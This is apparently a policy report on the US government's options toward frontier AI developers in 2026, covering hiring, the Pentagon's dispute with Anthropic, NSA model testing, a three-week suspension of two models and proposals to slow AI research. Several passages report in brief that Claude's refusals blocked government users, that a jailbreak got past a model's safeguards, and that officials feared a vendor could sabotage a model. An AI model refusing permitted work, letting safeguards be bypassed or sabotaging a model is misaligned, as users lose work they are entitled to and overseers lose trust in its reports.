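Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days. The Tech Force uses a faster procedure, Schedule A, which doesn't require agencies to rate and rank every applicant. A security clearance typically takes another two to six months, or longer for someone with foreign business ties. If an agency finished the ordinary hiring process before starting the clearance, a researcher who applied in January might start work between June and October.

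Much of this delay is avoidable. LawAI notes that political appointees have sometimes received clearances within days, and that agencies can issue interim clearances to people whose initial checks raise no concerns. A president who made an AI program a top priority could presumably get its first fifty employees cleared in weeks. Clearing five hundred would be harder, because the same investigators also handle everyone else who needs a clearance. A company can make an offer in the same week as the interview.

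Citizenship rules shrink the pool of candidates more than delays do. Most federal civil service jobs are open only to American citizens and nationals, and a full security clearance normally requires citizenship. These rules would exclude the many Chinese nationals at frontier developers, among others. Contractor-run laboratories can employ noncitizens for open research, but not for most classified work. Britain's civil service draws on a wider pool because it also accepts Irish citizens and many Commonwealth citizens with the right to work there.

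A program could put its open research at a civilian laboratory and admit only cleared citizens to a smaller classified site. This would keep more of the talent pool, but both groups would need to know the training methods, which would be the project's most valuable secrets.

### The proposed AI Force

On September 19, 2026, Trump announced an "AI Force", which could be another source of staff. "I am forming the AI Force, much like I did [the] Space Force," he wrote, as quoted in *Trump Announces New "AI Force"* (Klippenstein, 2026). He also promised to appoint an AI czar, according to *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (ABC News, 2026).

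The announcement gave little detail about what the force would do. *Trump floats 'AI Force' to boost industry* (Graham, 2026) quotes a promise to "cherish" and "help" AI while also "looking for BAD." A day later, *Trump wants an 'AI Force.' What would that actually look like?* (Graham, 2026) reported few details about the force's mission, legal authority or place in the government. Klippenstein describes officials and companies competing to fill in those details to their own benefit.

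The Space Force comparison is not very encouraging for recruitment. Trump ordered its creation in June 2018, and Congress established it in December 2019. It began with thousands of people who already worked on satellites and launches for the Air Force, whereas the armed forces have no comparable group of people who train frontier models.

Military pay scales wouldn't attract many AI researchers, but a new service could make better use of reservists. In June 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer, as part-time lieutenant colonels. A few dozen researchers might accept similar appointments and give good advice, but they couldn't run a rival laboratory while keeping their full-time jobs.

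### When AI does part of the work

This report has so far assumed that a program's staff are people, but at Anthropic, Claude does some of the work. The company reported in its October filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Engineers increasingly tell the model what to write and review the result. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

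These percentages don't translate directly into a number of employees. Someone still has to decide what code to write and whether it works, and Anthropic used ratings from its own models for the research estimate. The company is also still hiring quickly and has five times as many staff as at the end of 2024, so it evidently thinks people and AI agents are more useful together.

Anthropic expects the models' share to grow. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as a plan to "close the loop," or have AI improve AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Rijo reports that the company told investors in the amended filing that it might "imminently" reach the point its safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

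If agents do much of the research, a developer adds to its workforce partly by buying compute. Anthropic spent nearly six times as much on compute as on employees in the third quarter. Its research compute costs about $5 million a year per employee, 26 times the highest General Schedule salary. A federal program that hired 500 excellent researchers and gave them the laboratories' current computers would be badly understaffed by this measure, because each researcher could direct far fewer agents and run far fewer experiments.

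AI agents help the government in one way, because no pay ceiling applies to them and they don't need stock. An agency that can't offer a researcher $300,000 without special permission can sign a $5 million contract for agents' work if Congress has appropriated the money. A program with 100 good researchers and plenty of compute might now do work that would have taken several hundred people in 2024, and enough critical-position posts remain for all 100.

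The AI agents the program would use come from the companies it would be trying to beat. Those companies can use a new model for their own research before they release it, and their usual terms forbid using its output to train a competitor. Open-weight models avoid those terms but are less capable. Even if it paid higher salaries, the program would therefore need either the companies' permission to use their best models for this purpose or a legal way to compel access.

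## The Pentagon's AI contracts and its dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gets its general-purpose AI models from the companies that train them. In 2025 it signed agreements with four of those companies. In 2026 it tried to make one of them, Anthropic, drop its last limits on military use. Anthropic refused, and the department spent about seven months replacing Anthropic's models.

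### Four agreements in 2025

On July 14, 2025, the department's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each. The department can pay far less than the ceiling. OpenAI's award had come first, in June, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the department obligated just under $2 million at signing. The department later extended the agreement to June 2027, but the agreement's potential value, as listed in the federal contract database HigherGov, rose by one dollar, to $1,999,999.

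Public records can omit classified work, and other parts of the department make their own deals. Cyber Command, for example, signed a $3.5 million deal with OpenAI, also listed by HigherGov. Still, the four ceilings total $800 million, which the department may never spend. Even the full amount would cover only about a week of Anthropic's compute expense at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

OpenAI's award is an other transaction agreement, so most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation doesn't apply to it. The agreement pays a fixed amount for prototypes of AI tools for combat and office work. The department chose OpenAI through an open competition, and the other three awards followed about four weeks later.

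The time from solicitation to award varies widely for ordinary purchases under the FAR, from less than a month to more than four years in the Government Accountability Office's 2018 review of 129 weapons contracts. But a faster type of contract doesn't remove every delay. The government vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the most detailed public account of the dispute.

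Each ceiling comes to $100 million a year when spread over two years. The revenue figures below are approximate and come from company statements and press reports of the time.

| Company | Annual revenue around mid-2025 | $100 million as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet (Google) | $350 billion (2024) | 0.03% |
| OpenAI | $10 billion (annualized) | 1% |
| Anthropic | $4 billion (annualized) | 2.5% |
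| xAI | $500 million (forecast for 2025) | 20% |

The Pentagon contract money would have made much difference only to xAI. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning $200 million in just over a day.

### The demand and the ultimatum

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025, the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The contract terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding.

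In the fall of 2025, the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's internal platform for AI tools. The department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

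The department's position was that the law and elected officials should decide how the military fights, and that a vendor should have no veto. Michael's best evidence came from a meeting on December 4, 2025, where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. The court took this as an offer to be flexible, but a military planner would understandably object to it strongly.

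On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it didn't, Hegseth would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or the department might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because the label treats a company as a danger to national security and the act would treat it as essential.

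Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon.

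### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth never carried out the DPA threat, so no court has decided whether it would have worked. Three parts of the act matter for AI.

| Part | What it allows | Possible use in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title I | Putting government orders first, requiring capable companies to accept them, and allocating materials, services and facilities | Chips, power equipment or time on a cluster |
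| Title III | Loans, guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments that expand production | Chip or transformer factories |
| Title VII | Demanding information from companies, and protecting some cooperation between them from antitrust law | Reports on training runs and safety tests |

Title III still requires money from Congress. The Biden administration used the information powers in October 2023 to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share their safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Hegseth would have needed Title I. A company that willfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime, but the fine is at most $10,000 and the prison term at most a year.

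An order for the existing Claude Gov without its contractual limits would have been the easiest for the government to defend. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those limits and couldn't see how the department used the model, so removing them would have changed the contract but not the software. But the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government would have replied that a supplier can't escape the act by writing a veto into its terms.

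Forcing Anthropic to alter Claude would have been much harder to justify. Claude refuses some requests because of its training as well as the contract. According to the district court, Anthropic can't update Claude like ordinary software and has to replace it with a newly trained model. The government would therefore have been ordering a product that didn't exist, and the same Commerce Department rules let a company reject orders for items it doesn't supply or services it doesn't perform.

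However, Title I covers services as well as goods, and custom training is arguably a service Anthropic performs, since it had already made a special version of Claude for national security customers. Anthropic could also have objected on free speech grounds, because training largely determines what a model will and won't output.

A legal victory might not have given the department a model it could use. The act binds the company, but its researchers could still have resigned. The department also later argued in court that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a new version of Claude. If officials believed that about a willing supplier, they could hardly trust a model that the same people had been forced to train.

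### Two laws and two courts

On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* describes this as a departure from the ordinary ways of ending a supplier relationship. The first law, from 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company not accused of working for a foreign power.

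Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two suits on March 9, one there and one in San Francisco that also challenged the orders by Trump and Hegseth.

The courts disagreed from the start. On March 26, Lin blocked all the measures in the San Francisco case, but on April 8, three D.C. Circuit judges declined to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes them as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

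On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The department had first argued that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company has no access to a model after delivering it. Officials then cited the risk of a sabotaged update instead. Their entire justification was a four-page memo, which Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

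Lin concluded that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The 2010 law also gave Hegseth no power to stop defense contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But Lin left the department free to choose its AI suppliers and rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

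Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the case for the government. Thayer agreed that national security shouldn't end judicial review and that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

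On September 25, a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Claude's built-in restrictions had repeatedly stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas military operation. The majority also found that the department had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

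The evidence about refusals is weaker than it sounds. In the San Francisco case, the government's main example came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had also assured the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the military operation.

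At the oral argument in May, the judges in the majority had also stressed that AI is unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every large language model is unpredictable, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than the others. Trust was the only real difference, so other suppliers have reason to worry. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

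| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law behind the label | 2010 defense procurement law | 2018 supply chain security law |
| First ruling | March 26, for Anthropic | April 8, for the department |
| Main ruling | August 27, for Anthropic | September 25, for the department, 2–1 |
| Practical effect | Other agencies may use Claude, and defense contractors may do unrelated business with Anthropic | The department can keep Claude out of its systems, including those its contractors supply |

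On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed decisions favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, the label was still in force at the Pentagon and the wider boycott was blocked.

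### Setting terms through purchasing

The government can also write its demands into standard contracts to avoid arguing with each company. Hegseth's January order did this for defense. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, proposed something similar for civilian agencies in March 2026, about a week after Trump's order.

GSA's draft clause would let agencies use an AI system for "any lawful government purpose" and prohibit refusals based on the developer's policies. It would also require American-made AI and restrict the use of government data for training. A company that resold another developer's model would be responsible for that developer's compliance. The rule against refusals goes further than the change the Pentagon first sought from Anthropic, because a developer might have to retrain its model to comply.

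A standard clause costs the Treasury almost nothing and gives developers more to lose by refusing, since one that rejects it loses every agency as a customer at once. But sales to agencies are small. GSA (2025) announced in August that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. Since a developer selling at that price isn't relying on the revenue, it presumably wants government users to get to know its products, and may accept many conditions to keep them.

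The clause would probably have more influence through resellers. Palantir, whose Maven system helps the military sort and analyze intelligence, earns much of its revenue from the government and can't easily give up that business. A developer that wanted to sell through Palantir would then have to accept terms it might have refused from GSA.

### How much each side needed the other

The Pentagon had let itself become dependent on Anthropic. In Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Michael says that whatever one thinks of the dispute, it was a mistake for the department to be "solely reliant on one model." On March 5, the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. By September 10, just after that deadline, it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic. According to the Korean news site iNews24,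 the BBC reported on October 5 that the department had stopped using Claude, later than planned because so many systems contained it.

Seven months is quick for replacing software across the military. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both had reasons to present the switch favorably, but no evidence of serious harm to military work has appeared.

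One official was less positive, telling Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official mostly blamed the department's platform, which didn't let users build AI agents or connect the model to their email. So the Pentagon could buy the best model available and still get much less out of it than an ordinary customer does.

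Anthropic had little need for the Pentagon's money, but it was vulnerable to losing business from other customers. It told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Even a $3 billion loss would have been less than a tenth of the $33.3 billion Anthropic earned in the first nine months of the year, though a company as small as Anthropic was in 2024 might not have survived it.

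Lin blocked Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic after only four weeks, so its full effect is unknown. The label alone didn't scare investors much. Anthropic completed a record share sale in November, two months after losing in the D.C. Circuit.

The dispute might also make it harder for the government to recruit researchers. In the San Francisco case, 38 people who work on AI, including employees of major developers, submitted a brief warning that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. A federal laboratory would have to hire from the same field.

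Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic or soon returned to it. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency ordered Anthropic to stop work in early March, but by October the company was among those pledging AI tools to the department's Genesis Mission. The district court cites news reports that the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, the same month the company announced it for defensive cybersecurity. The agency is part of the Defense Department, which had just labeled Anthropic a risk.

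The Pentagon could drop Anthropic without losing much capability because OpenAI, Google and xAI had comparable models and accepted the Pentagon's terms. If one developer pulled well ahead of the others, the department would have to accept that developer's conditions, go without the best model or try to force the developer to comply.

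## Government testing and requests to hold back research

The government can also influence AI developers without buying anything from them. In 2026, without any new law from Congress, officials tested new models before their release, forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them for nearly three weeks, and asked developers to stop studying how AI might break encryption.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

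President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order sets up a classified benchmark of how well AI models can find and exploit software flaws. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models."

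A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials help choose these partners. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

Participation is voluntary, and the order says its testing section authorizes no mandatory license or permit for new models, but lawyers doubt that developers will feel free to decline. An analysis on Mondaq, a legal news service, warns that developers that stay out risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, notes that the government has no deadline for its answers and that developers have little ability to contest a classified decision.

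The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, and the 30 days apply only before a release to outsiders. A developer can use a new model for its own AI research as soon as training ends, without telling anyone.

### Who tests, and what has changed

The agencies had until August 1 to design the process. Tucker (2026) reported on August 7, in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, but that many details were confidential.

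The process seems to have affected some releases. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. VandeHei doesn't name the models or explain the objections, so outsiders can't tell whether the government prevented serious harm or just delayed some products.

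VandeHei also says the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the best models (test them by attacking them). The Commerce Department's small Center for AI Standards and Innovation also hears from the companies. The order gave neither agency new money, but it directed the government's personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the Tech Force, which has been slow to start.

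The NSA has the experience to answer questions about hacking and encryption, but it is less obviously the right agency to judge whether a model deceives its operators or could help someone make a biological weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody with relevant expertise can catch its mistakes. The paper recommends adding outside assessors from research centers that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. This would take more time and money, but those centers have secure facilities and qualified staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for funding.

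### Three weeks without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best-documented intervention took place outside the voluntary process. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government sent Anthropic an export control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that these were the company's most powerful models and had been out for three days.

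Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two of the company's models, inside or outside the United States. To ensure compliance, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

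The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, along with Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms, but this cooperation didn't protect Anthropic from a sudden order afterward. The government later relented, and customers were due to regain access on July 1, according to Moon (2026), *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. The government also restricted access to OpenAI's models, according to Parekh (2026), *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.

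This contradicts the executive order less directly than it might seem, because the order creates no licensing power but leaves agencies' existing legal powers in place. American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, and frontier developers have many foreign employees and customers. A single letter can therefore take a model off the market within hours. It is a crude tool, though, because it cut off hospitals and banks along with any hackers. It also didn't stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models to develop the next ones.

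### The NSA's request on cryptography

In the following months, the government tried to influence research. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They reported the findings to the government, and on December 2 the NSA publicly urged organizations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

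A day later, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

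Google, OpenAI and Anthropic probably paused their AI-powered cryptography work at the NSA's request. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two anonymous sources who say all three did. Google's work came to a near standstill in November, and one source says Anthropic's had been on hold since October. However, VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every company agreed.

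If the Reuters sources are right, a request without legal force halted a line of research at three of the world's leading AI developers. The request was fairly easy to accept because code-breaking research brings in little revenue and the companies had themselves reported the danger. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to make decisions about such work. The companies also knew from June that officials could do much more than ask. A request to stop training their next general-purpose models would be harder to accept because it would threaten their whole business, and Anthropic had already refused a Pentagon demand that mattered far less to its revenue.

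The pause also has drawbacks for security. One source told Reuters that it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese AI only 90 days behind American AI. Defenders need to know which algorithms are weak, and the companies best placed to find out have mostly stopped looking. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

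The NSA is now considering firmer rules that might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and let the government see important findings first. Some foreign researchers could lose access to their own results. Reuters couldn't establish whether these measures would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The measures would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to control advanced encryption programs and eventually failed.

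### Two bills that would supply legal force

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with five cosponsors from both parties. The bill would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, maintain risk management plans, assess catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. Smaller developers would have lighter duties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would also set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

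Officials would learn much more about what the companies are doing through these duties, but none of the duties would give them the power to stop a training run or a release. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

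The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. As the title suggests, the magazine thinks the list of traits is broad enough to cover existing models. The department would need funding from Congress and a large expert staff before it could enforce anything.

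Neither bill is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by September 17, but none had reached the House floor. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless Congress passes them first. Casar has said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress.

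Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act but much weaker than a ban. On November 30, he proposed mandatory testing, outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and a government power to block dangerous models, including those used only internally. He would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

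### What a delay achieves

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of this delay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

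The figure is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its staff and AI agents can keep running experiments with existing models, and can use chips that the training run would have occupied. When the run starts, it will benefit from six more weeks of improvements. Anthropic mainly loses the extra help the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. Losing two or three days out of 42 means that research continues at roughly 93 to 95 percent of its normal pace.

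A waiting period does more, because it slows the use of AI in research and applies to every new model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI).

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
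| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same model, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. Lifland's figures are also medians with wide uncertainty. Even so, they suggest that a government wanting more time should limit research inside the companies rather than delay one training run. Lifland favors a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research, which would restrict the experiments that a pretraining delay does not affect.

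#### One company or all of them

Another weakness of a voluntary delay is that competitors can keep working. If Anthropic stopped completely and a competitor was two months behind, the competitor would reach the same capabilities about two months later than Anthropic would have. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field.

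Under a binding rule, no American developer could gain an advantage by continuing while a competitor paused, so a pause could last much longer than one a company would accept alone. Such a rule might face less industry resistance than expected, because the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's first call to slow down in September, according to Parekh. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with the call.

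But an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. If they are about 90 days behind, a 60-day waiting period that delayed American superintelligence by 126 days could erase the US lead. The US might lose less ground in practice, since Chinese developers learn from American models and would have fewer advances to copy. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, and so would require an agreement with China. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

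### Is slowing cheaper than leading?

Slowing the companies would cost the government much less than outspending them. If it hired 200 excellent specialists to test models and inspect developers, and paid each of them Anthropic's average of $1.3 million a year, they would cost $260 million a year. That is about 1 percent of Anthropic's annual spending on research compute. Testing would also need computers, but far fewer than training a rival model.

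The government would still have trouble hiring those 200 people under its pay rules, and it would need more information from the companies than they now have to provide. To enforce a waiting period, inspectors would have to check whether engineers were using a new model to write research code or only to test its safety. They could hardly tell without seeing internal records and how the company was using its chips. Companies would also have less reason to report alarming discoveries voluntarily if officials kept responding with sudden restrictions.

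Slowing would mostly burden developers, who would lose revenue, and their customers, who would wait longer for better products and perhaps for medical advances. A modest delay doesn't seem to worry investors. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei announced the company's plans.

Slowing the companies would not put the government ahead of them either. The 60-day rule would delay the companies by about four months, while a new federal program would normally wait 22 months for its first funding. Officials could use the delay to fix vulnerable software or study a dangerous model, but they could not build a competitor in that time.

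## Taking over the companies: cost, legal power and staff

The government could also lead in AI by taking control of the leading companies. It would get working teams and running clusters. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the leading developers' compute would be worth about a year of progress.

Public ownership of AI companies became an ordinary political proposal in 2026. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders called for the public to own half of the big AI companies, and President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman has said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project," as quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, though Futurism reports that he doesn't think nationalization is very likely on the current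 path.

### Five kinds of control

People use "nationalization" for several quite different things.

| Form | What the government would control | What it would pay | What it would need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full nationalization | The companies, with their models, contracts and customers | The market value of the shares | An act of Congress |
| Forced merger under federal direction | Several companies' research and compute, which private owners might still own | Rent to the owners, plus any losses | An act of Congress |
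| Monopoly on large training runs | Who may train the largest models | The cost of its own project, and perhaps compensation | A new law, or a bold reading of the Defense Production Act (DPA) |
| Minority stake | A share of the profits and possibly some votes | The price of the shares, unless companies donate them | The companies' consent, or a tax paid in shares |
| Public-private or allied partnership | Whatever the contracts specify | Its share of the costs | Appropriations and willing partners |

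The monopoly might be the cheapest of these options. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a literal reading of the DPA lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services. If the government claimed enough chips for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model, even though shareholders would still own the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that experts dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

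The government might not have to compensate the companies for such a ban. In 1942 it closed most American gold mines so that miners and equipment could go to more urgent war work. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had never taken possession of the mines. AI companies would have a better claim in peacetime, particularly if the government used their chips itself.

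A partnership would be much slower. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and only later absorb the remaining projects. Companies and countries would join largely to get access to advanced chips. Belfield thinks it would be more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than a project run by a single state, but expects that building the institutions could take years or decades.

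### What two companies would cost

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, normally the property's market value at the time. The Supreme Court has recognized trade secrets as property since 1984, so the government would probably have to pay for model weights and training methods even if it didn't take the company's offices.

Anthropic now has a public market value, but it changes quickly. The company sold shares at $83 on November 18, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Trading opened the next day at $111.50, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). By early December the shares had closed at $119.68, which values the company at about $2.2 trillion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares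 Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*). If Congress had set aside just enough money to buy Anthropic at the offering price, it would have been about $660 billion short two weeks later.

OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, gives the latest figure.

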